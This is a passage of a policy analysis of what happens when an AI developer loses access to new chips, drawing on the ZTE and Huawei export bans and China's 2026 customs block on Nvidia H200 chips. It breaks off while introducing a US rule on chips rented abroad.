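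Five designs is a small sample, and the method has biases in both directions. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes frontier lives look slightly longer than they are. Excluding designs still in use makes frontier lives look shorter if those designs turn out to last the longest. Epoch AI also couldn't identify the hardware behind some frontier models, though it found that only nine of these could affect the result.

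Epoch AI considered the A100 finished. Under the seven-month rule, the last frontier model trained on it must have come out by about August 2024, roughly four years after the chip's release. Eighteen months later, AWS customers were still renting every A100 they could get. The H100 was released in 2022, so the median life of 3.9 years would end in 2026, and the longest life in the sample would end in 2026 or early 2027.

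These dates describe what developers chose to do when they could buy better chips. The standard for a frontier model also keeps rising. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Suppose a developer's fleet can complete a frontier run in three months. A year later, a frontier run would take the same fleet 15 months, even if every chip still worked perfectly. The developer could still train another model in three months, and better methods might make it more capable than the last, but rivals would be training much larger models.

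### How limited power shortens a chip's life

Many data centres can't get more electricity quickly, so their owners have to choose which chips to run on the power they have. The table compares three chip generations, using Epoch AI's figures for server power and peak performance. The power figures include 14% for other computing equipment but leave out cooling. Output is in H100 equivalents, meaning each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic (a low-precision format common in AI) divided by an H100's.

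| Chip | Power per chip | Output per chip | Output per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.93 kW | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| H100 (2022) | 1.45 kW | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| GB200 (Blackwell, late 2024) | 2.09 kW | 2.53 | 1.21 |

A site with 100 megawatts for computing equipment could run about 108,000 A100s, which would match the output of 34,000 H100s. The same power would run about 69,000 H100s, so replacing the A100s would double the site's output. Filling the site with GB200s would raise output to the equivalent of about 121,000 H100s. If the owner can't get more power, each A100 it keeps uses electricity that could do two to three and a half times as much work in newer chips. It may then make sense to scrap A100s that still work and earn money. An owner with spare power could add new chips and keep the old ones.

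The pressure to replace continues because each generation improves on the last. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that performance per watt rose 34% a year across AI supercomputers. For leading chips, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives roughly 40% a year. (It also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean about 29%.)

Kshirsagar expects this pressure to make the H100 uneconomical to run, because a newer chip would earn several times as much from each kilowatt. The H100 had no such advantage over the A100 at the rents he quotes. Dividing rent by power gives about $1.46 per kilowatt-hour for the A100 and $1.45 for the H100. A cloud company that replaced A100s with H100s would have doubled its computing output from the same electricity but earned no more rent. Output matters more to a developer that uses the chips itself, so it has a stronger reason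 to replace them.

Blackwell could change the calculation for cloud companies too. Kshirsagar cites an index on which it is roughly 25 times as efficient as older chips, but the table, which compares peak arithmetic, puts the GB200 at only 1.8 times the H100. Peak arithmetic probably understates the gain for serving customers, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Even so, 25 times looks far too high as a general figure.

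Google still runs eight-year-old TPUs at full use, even though Vahdat listed power first among the limits on the company's growth. This doesn't fit well with the view that limited power quickly forces old chips out. One plausible reason Google keeps the old TPUs is that it can't get enough new chips to replace them all.

### Running old chips for longer

An owner short of power gains from scrapping a working A100 only if it has a better chip to replace it. Under a resupply cutoff, the developer wouldn't have one, so it would have reason to keep each chip running as long as the chip's work is worth more than the electricity and upkeep. Power might also stop being scarce, since the developer could have sites meant for chips it can no longer get.

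Higher power bills wouldn't force it to retire H100s soon. On the same assumptions about electricity and cooling, the work an H100 does in an hour costs about 19 cents in power on an H100 and 11 cents on a GB200. That 8-cent difference is small next to an hourly rent of $2.10. The difference would widen as rivals moved to later generations of chips, but it couldn't exceed 19 cents unless electricity became more expensive.

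Ma reports an estimate by the research firm Alpine Macro that newer software makes an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Alpine Macro also argues that a larger number of older chips can often replace the latest ones for inference (running a finished model to answer users). A developer could therefore keep its newest chips for training and use its oldest to serve customers, though it would then have fewer old chips to strip for parts.

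Goedecke similarly argues that if AI investment collapsed, companies that could no longer afford new GPUs would probably keep running their H100s, and even their A100s, for six years or longer. A developer cut off from new chips would be in much the same position, even if it had plenty of money.

The argument is weaker for rented machines. If the government restricted only the developer, the cloud company that owns the machines could still buy new chips for other customers and would have the usual reasons to scrap the old ones. Physical wear would also matter more in later years.

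### Standing still while others grow

The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figure, after roughly tripling in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales as of the quarter that ended in July.

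The leading developers' computing capacity has grown faster than the world's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled each year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated these figures from the electrical power that OpenAI said its data centres had. Anthropic's capacity appears to have grown more than fivefold in a year, from about 209,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to between 1.1 and 1.3 million at the end of 2025. This estimate is less certain because it relies partly on a memo about Anthropic by its rival, OpenAI.

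Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's computing spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Spending gives only a rough idea of how fast their chip supply is growing, because rental prices have risen while new chips have become cheaper for the work they do. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, now has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, nearly as much as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

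A developer that kept all its chips but added none would shrink relative to others as they grew. If a rival quadrupled its stock each year, the developer's size relative to that rival would halve in six months and fall to a quarter in twelve. World capacity is currently growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, so the developer's share of it would halve in just under nine months. OpenAI had roughly 11% of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. With no new chips, its share would fall to about 4% after a year of growth at that rate.

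By Epoch AI's estimates, the total computing power of the A100's generation of chips rose by about a tenth between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Its share of all Nvidia computing power fell from 87% to 21% over the same period, because Nvidia sold so many H100s.

A cutoff aimed at one large developer could make the gap grow even faster. AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can supply, so competitors would probably buy the chips that the developer no longer could.

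## ZTE and Huawei: two companies cut off from American suppliers

The US government has already cut off two large Chinese technology companies, ZTE and Huawei, from chips they needed. Both make phones and mobile network equipment. ZTE stopped most of its business within four weeks of a US ban in 2018. Huawei, which the US restricted in stages from 2019, still grew slightly in 2020, and its revenue didn't fall sharply until 2021. Huawei had far more time to prepare and used it to build up stocks. Only part of the two companies' experience applies to AI developers, because ZTE and Huawei lost chips that they built into products and sold, whereas an AI developer keeps its chips and runs them.

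### ZTE, April to July 2018

ZTE broke US law by supplying American equipment to Iran and North Korea. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. The settlement also included a denial order, which bars a company from receiving US exports, but the Commerce Department suspended it for seven years on condition that ZTE committed no further violations. In letters sent in November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the US government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees. But it hadn't sent the promised letters of reprimand, and it had paid nearly all of those employees their bonuses.

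The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, activated the ban on 15 April 2018. Its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* barred anyone, in any country, from supplying ZTE with parts, software or technology that US export rules covered. It also barred anyone from servicing such items for ZTE, including those ZTE already owned, and defined servicing as "installation, maintenance, repair, modification or testing". The ban took effect immediately and was due to last until March 2025.

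On 20 April, ZTE (2018) said that the order threatened its survival and would also hurt its American suppliers. On 6 May, it told investors in an *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that it had since asked BIS to suspend the order. On 9 May, 24 days after the ban began, it reported in a second *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its "major operating activities" had ceased.

The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that ZTE had essentially run out of parts. Its three main divisions had almost stopped selling, its online phone shop had closed, and carriers such as Australia's Telstra had dropped its devices. ZTE told investors it still had enough cash, but it couldn't legally buy the Qualcomm processors and American optical chips its products needed.

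The quarterly figures in ZTE's *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement* show how deep the damage went and how quickly sales recovered.

| Quarter of 2018 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Cash flow from operations (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 27.5 | −0.2 |
| April to June | 11.9 | −4.9 |
| July to September | 19.3 | −5.2 |
| October to December | 26.7 | 1.0 |

The second quarter began two weeks before the ban. If ZTE sold at its usual pace in those two weeks, its revenue for the rest of the quarter was about a third of normal. Some of that revenue was probably payment for earlier work. Zhang and Mcmorrow (2018) therefore describe the shutdown as partial. By the last quarter, revenue was back to 97% of its pre-ban level, but ZTE lost 7 billion yuan over the year, mainly because of a new fine and losses from the shutdown.

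### How ZTE got its supplies back

The ban began to loosen for political reasons before ZTE had agreed to anything. Chinese officials objected to it during trade talks in Beijing in early May. On 13 May President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, because "too many jobs in China" had been lost to the ban, as Fortune (2018) reports.

On 8 June, ZTE accepted harsh terms, which it disclosed to investors in *Inside Information Announcement and Resumption of Trading* (2018). It would pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the agreement. Within 30 days it had to replace its entire board and dismiss every executive ranked senior vice president or higher. It also had to pay for a compliance coordinator who would report to both BIS and ZTE. A new ten-year denial order would stay suspended as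 long as ZTE complied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the existing ban in force until ZTE had paid. In July it allowed suppliers to support networks and phones already in use, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) ended the ban on 13 July, 89 days after it began.

The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018) that it wanted the settlement to "modify ZTE's behavior". By that standard the cutoff was powerful, since few other threats could make a large company replace its whole leadership in a month. But the president had publicly promised relief four weeks before the deal, so the case doesn't show how long Washington would have kept the ban if ZTE had refused.

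### Huawei, 2019 to 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, citing criminal charges that Huawei had evaded US sanctions on Iran. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything that US export rules cover. BIS would presume that licence applications for Huawei should be denied (BIS, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019).

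Within days, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) softened the restrictions on Huawei with its *Temporary General License* (2019), which let companies continue some dealings needed to maintain existing Huawei networks and equipment. BIS extended the licence until 13 August 2020, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Huawei's customers therefore had about 15 months of support, which ZTE's customers had lost immediately.

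The listing also did not cover many of the chips Huawei used, which its subsidiary HiSilicon designed and foreign factories such as TSMC made with American equipment. The Commerce Department closed this gap in May 2020 by requiring a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with certain American tools. It gave factories 120 days to deliver chips already in production (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, 2020).

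Huawei could still have bought ready-made chips from other designers. In August 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce extended the rule to those chips too (*Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*). The full cutoff took effect on 15 September, 16 months after the listing.

### What Huawei stockpiled

Huawei began stockpiling towards the end of 2018, according to TechSpot's *Huawei has spent billions on a two-year stockpile of American chips*. ZTE's ban had ended only a few months earlier, and Huawei's managers had presumably followed the case. Yicai Global reported that HiSilicon's chief executive told staff the day after the listing that the reserves would last at least a year.

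Each later deadline gave Huawei a reason to buy more. TSMC increased its output of Huawei's main base-station chip in late 2019 and shipped more than two million before the September 2020 cutoff. Those chips would supply Chinese mobile carriers through at least 2021, according to TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020). By May 2020 Huawei also had enough Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips for one and a half to two years, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020). These forecasts of how long the stocks would last came mostly from unnamed sources and may have been wrong.

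Huawei's phones were much harder to protect than its network equipment. Lee (2020), in *Huawei has sufficient chips for base stations in stock*, reports that Huawei's chairman, Guo Ping, was comfortable about the chip supply for network equipment but said the phone business used hundreds of millions of chips a year. At 200 million a year, a stock of two million phone chips would last less than four days, while two million base-station chips could supply a national network for more than a year.

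Huawei's revenue still grew by 3.8% in 2020, to $136.7 billion, though it had previously grown at double-digit rates. Barrett (2021), in *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off*, judges the stockpiling a failure because the phone business suffered anyway. That seems too harsh, since the stockpile gave the network business at least another year.

The larger fall came in 2021, when Huawei's revenue dropped by almost 29%, according to its annual results. Sales of phones and other consumer products fell by half, while sales to carriers fell by only 7%. Both the cutoff and the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, contributed to the drop. Huawei had sold Honor in November 2020 to a group that included a company owned by the city of Shenzhen, so that Honor could buy chips again.

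In September 2020 an expert told Fortune (2020) that the restrictions could threaten Huawei's existence. China's leading chip factory, SMIC, was two or three generations behind TSMC and couldn't buy the most advanced equipment. The expert was right that Huawei had no quick replacement, but the company survived. Almost three years later, in August 2023, it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a substitute processor made by SMIC. The processor was well behind the best foreign chips. It belonged to the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC had been making for Huawei five years earlier. Huawei now also sells AI chips in China.

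### Why ZTE stopped so much sooner

ZTE also had some warning. The suspended order had been in place for more than a year, and BIS gave formal notice a month before activating it. In their reply to BIS, ZTE's managers asked why the company would risk a penalty that would "effectively destroy the Company" to avoid disciplining a few employees. They could legally have bought extra parts throughout that year, but either they didn't expect BIS to act or they weren't willing to pay for a large reserve.

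Huawei could afford a larger reserve of parts than ZTE. Its revenue in 2020 was roughly eight times ZTE's in 2017, and it spent billions of dollars on stockpiling. The money was most useful before the deadline, because once a ban is in force, a company can still pay its staff and creditors but can't buy the missing parts unless somebody is allowed to sell them.

Chinese state support probably explains the two companies' survival better than the difference in timing does, because both companies had it. A state-owned company held 30% of ZTE, and Chinese diplomats took up its case. Huawei could rely on orders from China's state-owned mobile carriers, which were building a $170 billion 5G network. But political support couldn't supply ZTE with Qualcomm processors in May 2018 or Huawei with TSMC chips in October 2020.

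Substitute parts also do not explain why Huawei fared better than ZTE in the first year. ZTE had no time to redesign its products around other suppliers' parts. Huawei redesigned some of its base stations to avoid American parts after the 2019 listing, but it could do so only because foreign factories could still make its chips.

### Chips in products and chips in data centres

A phone maker uses up a processor in every phone it sells. If it builds a million phones a month and has three million processors when its supply is cut off, production stops after three months. An AI developer loses so few accelerators a year that it would still have most of them after two years, even without spares. Losing its chip supply would not by itself bring the sudden stop that ZTE had.

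An AI developer is more like the mobile carriers that had bought Huawei's base stations than like a manufacturer. The carriers' networks kept working after the restrictions began, and they mainly needed repairs, software fixes and equipment for expansion. Huawei itself was in both positions, because it sold servers and also ran its own cloud data centres. Each server it sold used up Intel processors from its stock, but the same processors in its data centres would keep working for years.

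An AI developer's income would therefore hold up much better than ZTE's did. The developer could serve its existing customers with its existing chips, though it would struggle to add many more unless its models needed less computing power. Rivals that were multiplying their capacity would put pressure on it, but that pressure would take months to become serious. The developer would have more time than ZTE had to negotiate, sue or wait for a change of policy. A government would also have to keep the measure in place for longer, and in ZTE's case the president was promising relief after four weeks.

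### What an AI developer could copy from Huawei

Stockpiling is in one way more attractive for an AI developer than it was for Huawei. Huawei had to store its chips until it needed them, but a developer with enough power and buildings can use extra accelerators immediately. It would therefore lose little if the cutoff never came.

Getting the chips is harder. Huawei had TSMC increase production for it, but AI accelerators are scarce and developers typically arrange capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A 120-day grace period, like the one in May 2020, would let a developer collect what it had already ordered and perhaps bring some deliveries forward, but the developer probably couldn't get enough chips for two years of growth.

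Stockpiled chips also become outdated. TechSpot wrote that many of Huawei's server processors were probably already out of date. If the computing AI chips do per watt keeps improving by about 40% a year, an accelerator stored for two years would be about half as efficient as a new one. It would still be useful as a spare, since it only has to match the machine it replaces.

Huawei's case shows the risk of tightening controls in stages. Huawei learned from each announcement what would be cut off next, and each delay let it buy more. An immediate order like the one against ZTE prevents this, but it gives suppliers, customers and officials no time to deal with side effects.

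The loss of support carries over more directly to an AI developer. Unlike a simple import ban, a measure as broad as the ZTE order would also cut the developer off from Nvidia's software and engineers, and machines that a technician could have repaired would stay broken. The permanent loss rate of 1% to 3% a year would then be too low, because it assumes that repairs continue. In both Chinese cases, the US government eventually allowed some support for existing equipment. It might do the same for an AI developer if businesses and public agencies relied on its models.

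### A foreign government and a friendly one at home

ZTE and Huawei were each cut off by a foreign government while their own government supported them. China could press Washington for relief, keep state-owned carriers buying from them and help a domestic chip industry catch up. A US developer that Washington cut off would not have its own government's support. It couldn't count on a government-backed factory to replace its suppliers three years later. US authorities could also reach its data centres, bank accounts and staff.

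On the other hand, an American company has better ways to resist. ZTE threatened legal action but got its supplies back through a settlement and diplomacy between two presidents. A US developer could sue as a domestic company and lobby Congress, and its American investors, cloud suppliers and customers would have their own reasons to help. The fact that ZTE gave in quickly is therefore weak evidence that a US developer would do the same, even if its hardware losses were equal.

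## China's customs block on Nvidia chips for its own developers

In January 2026, the Chinese government began stopping Nvidia's H200 chips at the border. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of them, and the US government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell them. In the ZTE and Huawei cases, a foreign government cut off the companies' chips while Beijing supported them. Here Beijing withheld the chips itself, making this the closest real case to a government using its border against its own AI developers. But its aim was to get developers to buy Chinese chips, not to punish them, and it let some Nvidia chips in when supplies ran short.

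### How the block developed

The dispute began with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The US started requiring a licence for it in April 2025 and granted some licences in August, but by then Beijing had turned against the chip. Wang and Delach write in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that could let an outsider spy on a chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied the allegation. From around August, Chinese officials effectively blocked H20 sales without announcing a ban. In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers at major ports had begun checking chip shipments more strictly.

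The pressure worked well. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that H20 sales could reach $5 billion the next quarter if political problems eased. They came to about $50 million. In its summary of Nvidia's next earnings call, the software company VectorShift attributes the shortfall to both politics and stronger competition in China, so Beijing's pressure may not explain all of it.

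In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Chinese officials called Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to emergency meetings and asked how many H200s they would need, according to Liu (*China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies*). Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 (Tom's Hardware, *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims*). By 8 January officials had reportedly told companies to pause their orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*).

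The following week, the US formally approved the sales with conditions, and Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter China. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter called the wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". These details come from The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters story. Server makers also received a customs notice to halt imports, according to MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026).

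Two weeks later Beijing changed course and approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It hadn't settled the conditions, and one source said they were too restrictive for the companies to place orders (The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*). DeepSeek, another leading AI developer, also got conditional approval. MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reports that in May the US cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy, but Beijing still hadn't formally approved imports.

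Chips finally began to arrive in the summer. In July Beijing planned to allow fewer than 200,000 H200s, less than half of what companies had requested early in the year, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* doubted that these had entered the mainland, but three people later told Reuters that some H200s had.

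### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, awaiting entry to the mainland. Two unnamed people gave Reuters this figure, in a story AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of these chips. Nvidia (2026) told investors that sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. In the next quarter it sold $2.4 billion of them under licence. At the reported price of about $27,000 a chip, sales in the two quarters come to at most about 120,000 H200s. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding a stock of around 500,000, mainly for Chinese customers, which may account for much of the rest.

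Nvidia itself has since stopped sending licensed Hopper products to China. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she didn't explain why it had stopped. If the halt continues, approval from Beijing might release only the chips Nvidia has already sold.

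### Control without a published rule

Beijing did all this without publishing a regulation. The customs instruction was the simplest part, because officers only had to recognise one model of chip and didn't need to know who would use it. Guidance to buyers worked earlier in the process, by discouraging orders. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, then decided which purchases could go ahead.

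Customs papers may not name the developer, but a government that approves each purchase can ask who the buyer is, whichever company imports the machine. In August, some of Nvidia's partners, including Lenovo, told Chinese customers that they could order H200 products again, though each purchase still needed separate NDRC approval (Goel, 2026, *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*).

Informal control is also fast. Beijing responded to the US approval within days and softened its position two weeks later, without drafting or repealing any rules. It could also choose which companies received chips and how they used them. Under the July plan, companies could use H200s only for training on public data.

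Officials also avoided committing themselves publicly, which left Beijing free to tighten or loosen the block during trade talks without openly reversing a policy. They gave no reasons for the January instructions and didn't say whether the ban was formal or temporary. The customs authority and two other agencies didn't answer Reuters' questions. Nvidia told investors in its annual report that it did not yet know whether China would allow any H200 imports.

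The same vagueness makes it hard for companies to plan. A developer can't sensibly arrange buildings, power and servers without knowing whether 10,000 or 100,000 chips will arrive. Suppliers have the same difficulty. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for H200 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to need.

Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes despite the block. By the end of October, a seller there was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or nearly $900,000, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was probably unofficial too, because the US still banned the H200 then, and growing demand for AI may explain part of the increase. Still, the high price suggests that the block kept out far more chips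 than smugglers could bring in.

### Why Hong Kong was a poor substitute

Beijing let companies send H200s to Hong Kong and run them there. Engineers on the mainland could then use the chips remotely, so developers would get the computing power without the hardware entering the mainland market.

In practice Hong Kong has too little room. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) gives the city's total data-centre capacity as about 581 megawatts. An H200 has the same rated power as an H100, so it needs about 1.45 kilowatts with its share of the server. All 600,000 chips would therefore need

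600,000 × 1.45 kW ≈ 870 MW

before cooling, half as much again as every data centre in Hong Kong has now. ByteDance and Tencent didn't even have data centres there when they received their first chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*.

### Why Beijing did it

The best-supported motive is to help Chinese chipmakers. The Information reports that Beijing withheld permission in order to protect them, and officials discussed making companies buy domestic chips in a set ratio to H200s. The rationing also fits this motive. Beijing released H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weaker, but reserved the inference market for Chinese chips, which are already good enough for much of that work.

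Chinese commentators also worry about dependence on Nvidia. Wang and Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that official media often warned about CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to program their chips. The more code Chinese engineers write for CUDA, the harder it is for them to switch to Huawei or another domestic supplier. The US had halted H20 sales without warning in April 2025, so Beijing had recent evidence that Washington could cut off a chip it had earlier allowed.

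Some evidence suggests that concern about spying motivated the block. Besides the July 2025 summons, China banned a range of foreign cybersecurity software around the time of the H200 instruction, and the public-data condition would keep customer information away from Nvidia's chips. But Beijing would be unlikely to let China's leading AI companies train models on the H200, on the mainland or in Hong Kong, if it thought the chip was seriously compromised. Security probably explains some of the conditions better than it explains the block as a whole.

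The evidence for a bargaining motive is mostly timing. Reuters raised the possibility that Beijing was using the restrictions as a tactic in talks with Washington. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) interpreted the January approvals as a sign of warmer relations before a planned visit by Trump. The summer deliveries fit this motive less well. In June the US had added Alibaba and the search company Baidu to a list of companies it believes are helping China's military, and in August it was reportedly preparing to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI partnerships. Beijing let chips in while relations were getting worse, which suggests its developers' needs mattered more than bargaining.

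### Chinese chips as a replacement

Beijing's plan depends on Chinese chipmakers replacing the blocked Nvidia chips. Huawei's products now rival the H20, but Chinese chips remain far behind the H200, and most Chinese developers still train on Nvidia hardware. Alibaba has designed its own chip for both training and inference, the Zhenwu 810E.

Demand for domestic chips is growing quickly. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, increased its revenue by 147% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Three smaller rivals, Biren, MetaX and Enflame, also grew rapidly. Global Times is state-run and has a reason to celebrate this growth, and these companies would probably have grown even without the customs block because of worldwide demand for AI chips and the US ban on Nvidia's best ones.

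Supply is the harder problem. The chipmaker SMIC is running at 98% of its capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest domestic chips, according to a research strategist at the bank Maybank cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). If SMIC has almost no spare capacity, telling developers to buy Chinese chips does little for them in the short term.

Hutong Research estimates that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share had shrunk to zero after Beijing blocked the H20. Both could be roughly right, because Nvidia sold a lot in China early in 2025 and very little once the block began.

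### How much of the shortage Beijing caused

Chinese developers faced restrictions from two governments at once. The table sets out which government withheld each source of computing power.

| Source of computing power | Main restriction |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips | US export controls |
| H20 | US licensing from April to August 2025, then Beijing |
| H200 | US ban until December 2025, then both governments, and mainly Beijing from May to mid-November 2026 |
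| Newest Chinese chips | Limited factory capacity, with both governments contributing |
| Chips rented abroad | US rule from November 2026 |

The number of H200 chips that the US licensed but Beijing kept out is a fair measure of Beijing's effect in the summer and autumn of 2026. The US allowed each approved company to buy up to 75,000 chips according to Reuters, or 100,000 according to the Financial Times. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, so Beijing had let in between 10% and 13% of their US allowance. The two companies might not have bought the full allowance, though ByteDance had been ready to order twice as much.

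Responsibility for the earlier delay is less clear. Wang and Delach report that in February the US State Department was holding up H200 licences by pushing for tighter conditions. Nvidia had still delivered no H200s when the US cleared the ten companies to buy them in May (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). Even if Beijing had welcomed the chips in January, few would have arrived before spring.

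Both US controls and Beijing's guidance lengthen the wait for domestic chips. US controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced equipment, which limits how many good chips it can make. Beijing's guidance sends more buyers to the companies whose chips SMIC makes, which increases demand for that limited supply. No published figures separate the two effects.

Developers also rented chips in other countries. Hutong Research estimates that foreign data centres supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had projected that Chinese companies would have access to the equivalent of about one million H100s abroad at the end of 2026. This reliance began after the US restricted chip exports in 2022, so Beijing's block can't have caused most of it. The block probably gave companies another reason to look abroad in 2026. By early November,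 they were rushing to secure foreign capacity, just before the US restricted their access to that too.

Together, those two estimates give a rough idea of how much computing capacity Beijing held back. If one million H100s make up 30% of Chinese companies' capacity, the total is equivalent to about 3.3 million H100s. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, though it has more memory, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have added about 18%. World AI computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so an 18% increase takes about two months at that pace. All two million H200s that Chinese companies ordered would have added the equivalent of about six months of growth, but Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock when they ordered.

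By this measure, the block set the industry back but did not cripple it. It could matter much more to a single company whose next training run depended on those chips.

### Models released during the block

Chinese developers continued to release strong models. In July 2026, six months after the customs instruction, the start-up Moonshot released K3, which Goel describes as almost a rival to the most advanced US models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have released models of similar ability. These developers presumably relied on chips they already had and on rented capacity, so they still had a lot of computing power despite the block on new deliveries.

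The models might still have been better, or arrived sooner, with more H200s. The clearest reported delay came before the H200 block. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged the company to use. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. In November 2026 Tencent warned that a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer, but that warning was about the new US rule on chips rented abroad.

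According to the Financial Times, Beijing relaxed the block in the summer, about seven months after the customs instruction, so that its leading developers could keep training advanced models. The block had begun to conflict with Beijing's wish to compete with the United States.

### A block on every buyer and a cutoff for one

Beijing's instructions applied to one chip and to every company that wanted it, but they were not a boycott of Nvidia. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia products in the quarter to July 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, although some may have resold them elsewhere. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, worth over $35 billion at list price.

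The NDRC could use the same approvals to cut off a single developer by refusing its purchases and allowing everyone else's. That developer would lose more ground to domestic rivals than ByteDance or Tencent did, because the customs block left every large Chinese company short of H200s.

A developer singled out by its government would also have less reason to expect relief. Beijing let chips in because it wanted all its leading developers to succeed. A government trying to weaken one developer would lack that reason to relent, unless it needed that developer's models itself.

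## The US rule of November 2026 on chips rented abroad

A developer that can't get chips delivered can rent them in another country and use them over a network, which is called remote access. Chinese AI companies have done this on a large scale since 2022. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this. The rule targets companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, so American developers can still rent chips abroad. But it shows how a government could cut off the chips a developer rents abroad as well as those delivered to it at home.

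### Why renting was legal

US export rules mostly cover the movement of goods, software and technology. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia that nobody could ship to China without a licence.

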